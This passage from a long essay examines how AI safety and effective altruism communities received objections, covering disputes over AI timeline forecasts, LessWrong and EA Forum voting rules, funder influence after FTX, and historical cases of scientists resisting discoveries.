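She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 percent a year. She then assumed slower progress, because a transformative system would be a harder target than one well-defined benchmark. Later research found instead that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and can be ten times faster on hard ones. A rate of 200 percent a year means a halving about every seven and a half months.

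Yudkowsky was therefore right that the forecast was too late and that its number for algorithms was doubtful. His reasons were partly right. He expected researchers to find a route that the forecast's model could not represent, but deep learning kept improving roughly in line with the known scaling laws. The largest surprise was that AI models improved a great deal when they used more computation to think before answering. According to Astral Codex Ten, this is too small a change to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before the 2050s either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and the first now looks likely.

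*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, gives Yudkowsky more credit. It treats the extra thinking as the kind of change he had warned about. It argues that averaging several estimates helps only if each one has some connection to reality. If you multiply five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five, but if one guess is meaningless, so is the answer. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematode worms, which the reply takes as a sign that the method was no longer connected to its subject.

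The worms are a fair reason for suspicion, but they did not cause the error. Alexander found that using only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the date. A method that gives about the right answer once somebody corrects one or two measurable inputs is better than one that "never works", though nobody will know whether the answer is about right until transformative AI arrives.

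Cotra revised her forecast repeatedly. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think AI could transform the world by automating AI research, without first having to do nearly every kind of remote work. Her January 2026 forecasts on Planned Obsolescence gave a 10 percent chance of AI research being almost fully automated that year. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her January forecasts about software engineering "much too conservative".

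### What Open Philanthropy believed

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, shifted the dispute from Cotra's method to the institution that had funded it. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had expected AI too late and underestimated its danger, and that funding decisions had been based on these views. He cited Cotra's median date and Carlsmith's risk estimate of about 5 percent. He asked insiders for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had directed substantial funding before ChatGPT's release. He said that evidence that people had been free to disagree would not satisfy him.

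In 2017, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise in which eight staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probabilities for AGI over time, without seeing one another's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, much earlier than Cotra's later forecast. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, said his own views at the time had been wrong but that people should not treat them as representative of Oxford.

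The answers about Open Philanthropy were less conclusive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant thought most of its AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with earlier dates and higher risks than Yudkowsky's thresholds, because staff believed they could do more good there. Somebody who had worked on Davidson's model of a faster takeoff said its basic argument existed by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality. The two feared convincing others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous.

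If these recollections are accurate, Yudkowsky was wrong about what many insiders believed, but his complaint about what they told everyone else was reasonable. Outsiders saw a long report with a median near 2050 and could not see the earlier dates that insiders privately expected. The recollections come mostly from people with a stake in the answer, and nobody in the discussion went through the grants one by one.

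Others questioned whether Cotra's date was wrong. Matthew Barnett pointed out that her definition requires the world economy to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. He still considered about 2050 a reasonable median date for that growth, and his own median was about 2045. The blogger titotal objected that nobody can call a forecast of AGI bad before AGI exists.

In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. One participant guessed that Cotra's 2020 median for an AI capable of this would have been about 2056. On those figures, Yudkowsky's date will be closer than Cotra's only if such an AI appears before 2043. Yudkowsky said his real answer to Cotra had been that neither of them knew, and that he named a direction only because people insisted on one.

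### Forecasts with scores

Most of these people chose how to word their predictions, and nobody scored them. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute checked who had been right.

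Both groups had underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
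| Gold-level score at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result favours the experts by almost 4 to 1. The four rows amount to roughly one piece of evidence, because they all reflect the same underestimate of how fast language models would improve. The olympiad ratio may also be too high. One participant in the argument about Open Philanthropy noted that the tournament's full report implies the superforecasters gave that result at least a 5 percent chance, which would reduce the ratio to less than 2 to 1.

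Superforecasters were even further off on the cost of training AI. According to the same discussion, they expected in 2022 that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million and that costs would reach only $300 million by 2050. Cotra had predicted in 2020 that companies would be spending $1 billion on a run by 2025.

General pessimism about technology does not explain this, because the forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Across all the questions whose answers are known, superforecasters and experts working in their own field were about equally accurate. Both did far better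 than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The accuracy scores don't show whom to believe about the danger. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, it found no significant link between short-term accuracy and how likely people thought any of the long-term catastrophes were. But only a few of the questions were about AI, and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so the overall score is a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI. On the AI questions, the superforecasters did worse, and they also tended to worry less about AI. In a separate study of 22 people by the institute, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptical group, made up mostly of superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent.

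The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happens this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

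Most of Etzioni's respondents said in 2016 that superintelligence was more than 25 years away, which means after 2041. A decade later, the typical expert on the panel still puts a less extreme milestone after 2041, so the respondents' estimate may turn out to be right. Etzioni's inference that something 25 years away was nothing to worry about was weak.

The panel may also be repeating the 2022 mistake. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

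### What a rejection is worth

Forecasters inside the field have erred in both directions too. MacAskill remembers leading researchers arguing in 2017 that AGI was about five years away. He thinks they had remarkable insight into why larger models would work, but they were too early. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), almost everyone who revised a forecast during 2025 moved it later, and everyone who revised one between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

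Rejection usually makes an objection less likely to be right, though a rejected critic can easily take it as a sign of being ahead of the field. Suppose a community rejects 90 percent of wrong objections and, because it is stubborn, 60 percent of right ones. An objection that had an even chance of being right then has a 40 percent chance once the community rejects it. Rejection would count in an objection's favour only if the community rejected right objections more often than wrong ones. Matthews and Yudkowsky both had objections about timing rejected, and later events have strengthened only Yudkowsky's.

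Matthews has replaced his old rules with a new one, to trust the people who predicted transformative AI "much, much more". He has some evidence for it. At the end of 2024, Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions about AI in 2025, although they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, surprised people in 2024 by forecasting $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews says the total was heading for $650 billion or more.

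This is a good reason to listen to such people about what AI will be able to do next year, but a weaker reason to adopt their views on how dangerous AI is, since the tournament found no link between the two kinds of judgement. The rule also gives no way to choose among them when they disagree. In 2017, the dates given by the eight people in Ord's exercise, Ord included, ranged from 2024 to 2079.

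## How forums and funders came to reject objections

An objection can fail before anyone shows that it is wrong, because some readers never see it and others may trust someone else's verdict or keep quiet to protect their careers. Votes are the easiest factor to study, but they don't explain every case. SL4 had no votes when Yudkowsky attacked Hibbard's proposal there, and Karnofsky's critique scored well on LessWrong even though the Singularity Institute rejected its argument about tool AI.

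### How an early vote grows

LessWrong began on a version of Reddit's software, which puts popular comments first. On such sites, a comment's position greatly affects whether readers see it. One Reddit post pictured in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) had 29,266 comments, but the page displayed only the top 200.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in LessWrong threads, which are much shorter. Suppose 1,000 people read the first comment in a thread, a fifth of the remaining readers leave after each comment, and one in fifty readers of each comment upvotes it. The first comment gets 20 upvotes and the tenth gets fewer than three, even if they are equally good. Later readers also see those scores and may take them as a sign of quality.

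In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured this last effect separately, through a five-month randomised experiment on 101,281 comments at a news site similar to Reddit. They gave 4,049 comments an artificial upvote and 1,942 an artificial downvote, and left the rest alone, according to the encyclopedia article *Social influence bias*. An artificial upvote made the first viewer 32 percent more likely to add another, and comments that received one ended with ratings 25 percent higher on average. Since the researchers picked the comments at random, differences in quality can't explain the higher ratings.

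The artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explained in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that some people added downvotes while others corrected the score, and these reactions cancelled out in the long run. So the experiment does not support the common belief that one hostile early reader can permanently lower a comment's score. A critic may lose more from an early upvote on someone else's comment.

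MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that upvotes led to more upvotes under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. It isn't obvious which of these subjects an argument about AI risk resembles. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who did not take part in the study, wondered whether people on that site were simply inclined to be positive.

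*Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, pointed out that the test site did not sort comments by popularity. On a forum that does, an early upvote also gives a comment a better position, so the bias is probably larger there. Other readers can correct a downvote only if they still see the comment.

### LessWrong's rules, then and now

*Hide comments in downvoted threads is now active* describes a rule LessWrong used in the early 2010s. Once a comment's score fell to −4, the site hid the comment and every reply beneath it from the list of recent comments, and deducted 5 karma points from anyone who added a reply. Readers who might have voted the comment back up were then unlikely to see it.

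The penalty also applied to people who answered good replies to downvoted comments. One user got the warning when trying to answer a reply at +12, because the comment above it was at −9. Another admitted to using the rule to bury an argument involving Wei Dai. This user went up eight levels from one of Dai's comments and downvoted somebody else's comment, which was at −3. Dai's comment and the rest of the discussion promptly disappeared from the list. Dai later said the discussion had been productive for him.

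Supporters of the rule wanted to stop trolling. Several users said they had seen hardly any, and one complained that the word was applied to very different people, including those who sincerely held strange views and those whose reasonable views angered voters. But the supporters had a decent argument that somebody had to spend time refuting a bad comment while it stayed visible. The rule also affected insiders, since one of Yudkowsky's own comments stood at −19.

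Other users targeted particular people with their downvotes. In *Downvote stalkers*, a member reported that several people at meetups said they had posted often until one post brought mass downvotes, and now commented only on Scott Alexander's blog. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that mass downvotes drove away some contributors, a loss that comment scores don't measure. LessWrong disabled downvotes in December 2016 (Vaniver, 2016, *Downvotes temporarily disabled*) and later restored them.

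In the early years, each vote counted for one point. Now established users' votes can count for more. According to a table by jimrandomh and other contributors, an ordinary vote is worth 1 or 2 points, and a "strong" vote, which a user gives by holding down the button, is worth between 1 and 16, depending on the user's karma. Suppose a newcomer posts an objection as a comment, which starts at 1 point. Five other newcomers upvote it, adding 1 point each, and then a user with 25,000 karma gives it a strong downvote worth 10. The comment's score is now −4, low enough that the old rule would have hidden it. LessWrong also automatically restricts how often heavily downvoted users can post.

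Users earn karma from earlier votes, so this system gives the most power to people whose contributions the forum already liked. The EA Forum has a similar system. In its discussion *Vote power should scale with karma*, one user thought a veteran's strong vote was too powerful, at 8 points compared with a newcomer's 2. The user had seen a couple of heavily weighted votes bury reasonable comments about animal welfare. Another replied that weighted votes help keep moderation manageable, and said they usually agreed when a post's score fell below zero.

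Until 2022, a reader who thought an objection was mistaken but well argued had to express both opinions with one vote. LessWrong tried a separate agreement vote in *Open Thread—Jan 2022* (2022) and extended it to all new comment threads on 24 June. Readers now use the karma vote to show whether they want more comments of that kind, and the agreement vote to show whether they agree. A day later, david_reinstein (2022) proposed the same change for the EA Forum in *"Two-factor" voting*, and that forum soon adopted it.

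A useful but unpopular comment can now have +20 karma and −15 agreement and stay near the top. This is a clear improvement, but it applied only to comments, and critics tend to put their longest arguments in posts. Readers may also not judge usefulness separately from agreement. One user predicted at the launch that the two scores would usually move together, except in cases such as excellent statements of views that people reject.

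### Reasons for not engaging

Most readers can't check an argument about decision theory or neural networks, so they rely on somebody who can. This is sensible for each reader but makes the group less reliable. If 101 readers judge an objection independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If they all copy one author who is right 80 percent of the time, the majority will be right only 80 percent of the time, though the verdict will look unanimous.

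Some insiders, including Garfinkel, have objected to this deference. *Against EA community received wisdom* questions the community's consensus on practical matters, such as how much peer review helps and whether the EA Forum is a good place to look for the truth together. Its writer does technical AI safety research and thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. Deference is safest when the trusted author has a track record that someone else has scored, and few of the early authors had one.

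Forum regulars also tell critics that somebody has already answered their point. This saves time when the old answer fits. Yudkowsky, for example, had no reason to write a new reply each time somebody told him that a powerful AI would rewrite any constraint on it. The practice fails when readers mistake a new objection for a similar one they already know, as several commenters on Barnett's essay did.

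An answer can also go out of date. Anyone who replied to a critic in 2023 by linking to Bensinger's 2013 essay was assuming, without argument, that programmers must set a machine's goal before it understands language.

Another problem for outsiders is that they use their own vocabulary. LessWrong readers needed a long exchange to work out what Loosemore meant by his "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". LessWrong advises new users to read for a while before posting, and warns them that quick downvotes probably mean they have broken a norm or missed some expected background. This advice prevents a lot of confusion, but it leaves critics to do all the translating into the forum's terms. An organiser of an Open Philanthropy contest for essays on AI admitted that the judges might fail to recognise an excellent point because its style and conventions were unfamiliar.

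Academics have the same complaint about the AI safety community. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, language processing researchers say that newcomers who study the inner workings of models ignore the main academic venues and therefore reinvent existing methods. AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in those venues. They tended to answer that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write papers for them, and they were too busy.

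People who expect superintelligence within a few years have good reason to skip peer review, more so than researchers in most fields. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". But those who skip peer review need another way to hear from outsiders, and the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, does not easily provide one. It admits authors who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and its moderators do not consider a job in AI alignment sufficient.

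Readers also lose patience with critics who overstate their case or repeat it, as some did with Loosemore. A critic's manner is somewhat informative, because someone who ignores every reply may also have ignored evidence when forming the objection. But a critic whose original point nobody has answered has good reason to repeat it, so repetition is then a much weaker sign that the critic ignored evidence.

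### Cremer and Kemp's paper

Critics who can ignore a low forum score may still need a grant. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that Coefficient alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Funders, researchers and company staff often share offices, friends and partners, so critics may stay quiet even if no one threatens them. The same kind of caution discouraged public criticism of OpenAI, but critics who needed grants were worried about their own income.

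The best-known complaint about this came from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two early-career researchers of existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. "Democratising Risk", a paper they released in late 2021, argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method. They said the field's dominant outlook, which they called the "techno-utopian approach", mixed the question of what might cause human extinction with a contested moral theory about how valuable a vast technological future would be.

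They also thought the field used vague definitions, made little use of established research on risk assessment, and represented the values of very few people. They considered the approach dangerous as well as weak, because anyone who believes that trillions of future lives are at stake can justify extreme measures, such as mass surveillance. They wanted a more diverse field, and democratic control over the policies it recommends.

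Cremer wrote on the EA Forum that the paper went through 28 versions and was reviewed by more than 20 people before publication. She and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. She said that some reviewers gave careful and useful criticism, while others accused her and Kemp of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Some told them that the dominant approach did not exist and that the community already welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, these same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She also wrote that senior scholars had warned in private that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding, and that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors.

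This is the authors' own account, and they said they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. A rejected author can easily mistake a harsh review for suppression. But even if senior colleagues were wrong about the funders, they could still discourage a junior researcher.

The public response on the forum was much warmer. MacAskill wrote that it pained him to hear what the authors had gone through, and offered to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. Other readers praised his reply. Many people also thanked the authors privately, and some said they had reached similar conclusions but did not want their names attached to those conclusions.

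### After the collapse of FTX

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. His foundation had launched the Future Fund earlier in 2022 to support work on AI safety and other long-term risks, and the fund collapsed with the company.

When they released the paper, Cremer and Kemp called for breaking up the movement's large funding bodies and relying less on technology billionaires. The collapse of FTX less than a year later made that advice look very good. But they deserve only partial credit, because they mainly worried that donors would distort what people studied and said, and they did not predict a fraud. The collapse also has no bearing on whether the field defines and estimates existential risk properly.

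Cremer returned to the subject in a 2023 article for Vox. Griffes (2023) posted it to the EA Forum as *How effective altruists ignored risk*, and one of the first commenters said it raised "very legitimate concerns" about how the movement's institutions worked. The commenter was also upset by Cremer's reports of people too frightened to voice doubts.

Others rejected her claim that effective altruists could have avoided the disaster by knowing more. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that large investors such as Sequoia and SoftBank had billions at stake and missed the problem too. Griffes replied that those investors were competing to close deals quickly, while prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried and known FTX's staff for years.

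Cremer also described a leaked 2019 draft in which staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body, tested a way of scoring its conference attendees. Attendees earned points for intelligence only if their IQ was above 120. Work on global poverty or climate change scored low, and work on AI or at the movement's own organisations scored highest. The person behind the draft told Cremer that the centre had dropped the measure and agreed that the community should hear about it, but Cremer wrote that the community never did.

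The most popular comment, at +51, was that charities and companies commonly keep databases of their contacts. That is true, but it addressed the part of her story that was easiest to defend. Another reader doubted that such databases usually include guesses at people's IQ.

### The argument over openness

In 2022, members of the effective altruism community held a contest with prizes for the best criticism of the movement. The contest is the main evidence that effective altruism welcomes criticism, but one entry shows the limits of that openness. On 31 August, a pseudonymous author warned that effective altruists had a conflict of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The entry won no prize, although one panellist highlighted it because relying on a few donors was an important risk. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed about ten weeks after the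 warning.

About ten effective altruists, writing anonymously in January 2023, thought this case was typical. They argued that the movement welcomes "shallow" criticism, which proposes small technical changes in familiar language, but resists "deep" criticism, which questions the movement's basic methods or leading figures. They accepted that funders sincerely asked for frank views, but thought an applicant who noticed who received grants, and how well the grant-makers knew one another, would be sensible to keep quiet.

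John Halstead, a researcher in the movement, disagreed. He and a co-author had made a deep criticism of effective altruists, arguing that most of the money they had spent was far from doing the most good it could, and the community had rewarded him for it. He asked which major critics, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious personal consequences or had needed to hide their names. Halstead also thought people were using FTX to promote reforms that the movement had already rejected for good reasons. He argued that if effective altruists voted on how Open Philanthropy spent roughly $10 billion, many more people would want to count as effective altruists.

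His own case is good evidence that a deep criticism can succeed when it comes from someone who shares the movement's language and methods, but we can't infer from it how an outsider would have done. His question about critics who suffered is hard to answer fairly, because people who kept quiet can't be counted. But the anonymous authors can't identify those people either, and their definition makes the charge difficult to refute, since they can call any criticism shallow once the movement accepts it. Halstead did agree with them that rich donors had too much influence over what the community did and that it needed better safeguards.

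### Which step failed

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, looks more widely at the same community, covering its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The researchers argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, choose a career through the forums, and end up at an AI company still reading papers posted on the forums. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the weaknesses the 2024 study found as heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. Ahmed and colleagues describe how such a culture sustains itself, but they do not measure how often it rejects correct objections.

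The philosopher of science Helen Longino has proposed four conditions under which criticism makes a community's beliefs more reliable. The community must have public venues for criticism and shared standards that both critics and defenders can appeal to. It must treat people as roughly equal in intellectual authority, so that no view wins because of its holder's position. And its beliefs must change over time in response to criticism.

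AI safety meets the first condition better than most academic fields. Anyone can post a 10,000-word critique on LessWrong, and the person it criticizes may well reply. The old rule about hidden threads was an exception, but it didn't affect Karnofsky, Hoffman or Barnett, who all wrote their own posts.

The community also has shared standards, such as giving explicit probabilities and being unusually willing to say what would change one's mind, but people have not always applied them evenly. Cremer and Kemp complained that reviewers demanded far more evidence for the benefits of democracy than anyone had demanded for differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Halstead replied that Bostrom's papers on that idea had gone through peer review. But peer review is a fairly low bar, and passing it doesn't show that reviewers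 held both claims to the same standard.

Authority was much less equal. Established users' votes now carry more weight, and a few funders pay for much of the research. Long before that, readers already deferred to a handful of authors. Longino's standard allows experts more authority than beginners, so some of this inequality is harmless. It does harm when the people with authority are the ones whose claims are in dispute, as the institute's leaders were in 2012.

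The clearest failure was in acting on objections. Readers praised Karnofsky's post, but his argument about tools changed little at the institute. MacAskill welcomed Cremer and Kemp's criticism, and a panellist singled out the warning about cryptocurrency money, but the movement still depended heavily on FTX when FTX collapsed. Twelve years passed before Habryka said that Dai's alternatives looked like better bets. In each case the critic had a venue and a polite audience, but the people who could have changed course didn't have to record what they would do about the objection or revisit it later.

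## What the later accepted objections had in common

Seven of the nine objections below won at least partial acceptance. A trait shared by those seven is little evidence of what makes an objection good if the objections that failed share it too. The premise numbers in the table are those of the early argument. The years run roughly from the first full statement of an objection to the first clear concession or favourable review.

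| Objection | Dismissal | Premise | Rival mechanism | Checkable early | Critic's standing | Tone | What changed minds | Years | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson on takeoff, 2008 | Answered at length | 1 | Many small advances that spread | Partly | Economics professor, fellow blogger | Courteous | Deep learning, Christiano's essay | 10 | Speed once AI does AI research |
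| Hibbard on smiling faces, 2003 | Answered, then used as an example of error | 3 | Trained emotions | Partly | Computer scientist outside MIRI | Charged Yudkowsky with contradiction | Hibbard changed his own | None | Whether the smiley-face example was fair |
| Loosemore on literal machines, 2014 | Voted down and answered | 2, 3 | Many weak constraints | Partly | College teacher, outsider | Combative, overstated | GPT-4 | 9 | How often models ignore what they understand |
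| Karnofsky on tools, 2012 | Praised, then answered | 4 | Calculating without acting | Partly | Head of a charity evaluator | Polite, very confident | Chatbots | 11 | How much safety tools offer |
| Coherence critics, from 2018 | Rarely disputed, often disregarded | 4 | From some critics | The logic, yes | AI researchers, a philosopher | Measured | Argument, then experiments | 3 for the logic | Whether training brings consistency anyway |
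| Dai on Friendly AI, 2013 | Answered | 5 | A rival plan | No | Respected insider | Mild | MIRI's failure, old threads reread | 12 | Whether his plan was better |
| Hoffman on OpenAI, 2017 | Mostly ignored | 5 | A race between rivals | Partly | Blogger with contacts in the field | Blunt | ChatGPT and the race around it | 9 | Whether others would have done the same |
| Yudkowsky on biological anchors, 2021 | Set aside | Timing | An easier route to AI | Yes | Founder of the field | Scornful | Data on algorithms | 4 | Whether his reasons were right |
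| "AI is far off", 2014–2022 | Rebutted | Timing | From Marcus only | Marcus yes, Brooks no | Well-known scientists | Confident | Progress in AI, against them | None | Dates of the most extreme milestones |

Two failures are too few for a fair test, but most of these critics made several claims and got some of them wrong. Loosemore was right that context would correct literal readings, but wrong that no highly intelligent machine could knowingly defy its makers' intentions. Hanson was right about shared architectures and wrong about Cyc. Comparing claims by the same person is useful because reputation, manners and employer stay the same, so they can't explain why only one of the claims was true.

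### Four possible explanations

A critic who attacks one premise is more likely to be right than one who attacks the whole conclusion, partly because the second critic has to be right about more things. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that takeoff will be gradual, and a 30 percent chance that a gradual takeoff would be harmless. A critic who predicts only a gradual takeoff has a 60 percent chance of being right, while one who also concludes that it will be harmless has an 18 percent chance of being right about both.

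In these cases, objections to a single step generally held up better than broader ones. Hanson and Shah each attacked one step, whereas the people who told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible attacked the whole project, and the answer they got still looks good. Hibbard is an exception, because his complaint about tiny smiley faces was very narrow but his proposal was still unsafe.

Long objections have a different advantage, because one correct claim is enough to vindicate them in part. Someone who makes ten independent claims, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one right. Two of Loosemore's five main claims have held up, which is less impressive than if he had made only those two.

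Several critics reasoned from how working systems behave instead of from an ideal agent. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, Hanson's was Engelbart's laboratory, and Loosemore's were neural networks and people. But this does not distinguish the accepted objections from the rest. Brooks and Marcus also reasoned from working systems, and Hibbard pointed to the face recognition of his day, while Shah and Thornley found a real gap in the coherence argument by logic alone.

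A weaker version of this explanation may still hold. A working system can show that something is possible, as Google Maps did for software that finds the best action without taking it, but it is much weaker evidence that something is impossible. Brooks could learn little about later networks from those of 2014, and Engelbart's laboratory now looks like weaker evidence about AI-driven research than Hanson thought. Even this version has an exception, because Loosemore inferred that logic engines would never match people, and nobody has built one that does.

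Whether a claim can be checked seems to affect how soon people judge it, but not whether they accept it. Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress took about four years to settle because people could measure the rate. Marcus's claim that deep learning was hitting a wall took about three, and he was wrong. Nobody can directly check Dai's claim that a small team would build mistaken philosophy into a machine without noticing, unless a team builds the machine, and he waited twelve years for a partial concession.

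Even a prediction that comes true may persuade fewer people than expected. The standard example is a French prize competition of 1817, which Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered with a wave theory of light. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who believed light consisted of particles, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This seemed absurd, but another judge did the experiment and found the spot.

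According to Bolinska and Martin's *The Tragedy of the Canon*, the judges of Fresnel's wave theory cared more about how simply it explained an effect they already knew than about the bright spot it predicted, and those who believed in particles kept their view for some time. Popular accounts instead credit the spot with winning the argument for waves. Similarly, AI projects did come to share architectures, as Hanson expected, but Yudkowsky still thinks events have favoured his own side.

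Insider status is the hardest explanation to test. Dai and Yudkowsky were central members of the community that rejected their objections, while Hibbard and most of those who called AI distant were outside it. But insiders partly decide which objections are accepted, and they may be more willing to reconsider one from a fellow insider. According to *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025), the sociologist Stephen Cole found in 1970 that scientists respond mainly to a paper's quality but also, to some extent, to its author's reputation. Insiders also made plenty of mistakes, such as Dai's fear that decision theory would hasten AI. Nine cases are too few to tell whether insiders' objections were accepted because they were better or because of who made them.

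Critics' independence may matter more than whether they belonged to the community they criticised. In *Postmature scientific discovery?*, Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986) argued that risky research falls mostly to well-established scientists, who can afford to fail, and to marginal ones, who have little to lose. Lederberg was a medical student when he looked for sexual reproduction in bacteria, which most biologists thought did not occur. Similarly, Hanson had a professorship in another field, Karnofsky ran his own organisation, and Loosemore had little standing on LessWrong to lose. The table has no obvious example of a junior researcher who needed a grant from the people he was criticising. Such researchers may have had no objections, or they may have kept quiet, like the readers who agreed with Cremer and Kemp only in private.

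### Barber on resistance

In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber asked why scientists themselves resist discoveries. The historian I. B. Cohen remarked, in a review that appeared in Garfield (1992), *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science*, that people who imagine scientists welcome anything new often ignore this subject. Mir and Ausloos report that Barber gave examples of scientists rejecting ideas because they went against current thinking, came from another specialism, or came from somebody of low standing.

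All of this happened in the disputes about AI. The ideal agent was the dominant idea when Karnofsky proposed tools. Hanson argued from economics with people who thought mainly about minds and code. Loosemore's publication record counted against him. According to Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Barber also noted that resistance conflicts with open-mindedness, one of the strongest values in science. Forum members who take pride in changing their minds may find their own resistance especially hard to notice.

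But Barber's causes apply equally to objections that failed. Hibbard was an outsider with an unfashionable idea, and Marcus was a psychologist telling engineers that their method was reaching its limits. Barber's account can explain why a community rejected a correct objection, but it doesn't help identify which rejected objections are correct.

Some rejections also have causes other than resistance. In 1937 the editors of *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle, a discovery for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. They already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks, and offered to keep his until they had room. Krebs sent the paper to another journal, which published it within two months. Forum posts may go unanswered for similarly mundane reasons. Ngo admits that fear accounts for some of the silence about OpenAI, but nobody knows how much.

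### Stent on premature claims

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be biased. He called a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps.

His main example was Oswald Avery's finding, in 1944, that DNA carries hereditary traits from one bacterium to another. Geneticists knew about the result but could do very little with it. They thought DNA was as monotonous as starch, repeating the same four units in the same order, and so could not store information. At a 1950 symposium on the first half-century of genetics, only one of 20 essayists gave Avery more than a passing mention, and that essayist doubted that Avery's substance was pure DNA.

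By then Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units vary with the source of the DNA, so DNA might not be monotonous after all. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 percent of the virus's DNA enters and at least 80 percent of its protein stays outside. Within months, biologists were speculating about a genetic code.

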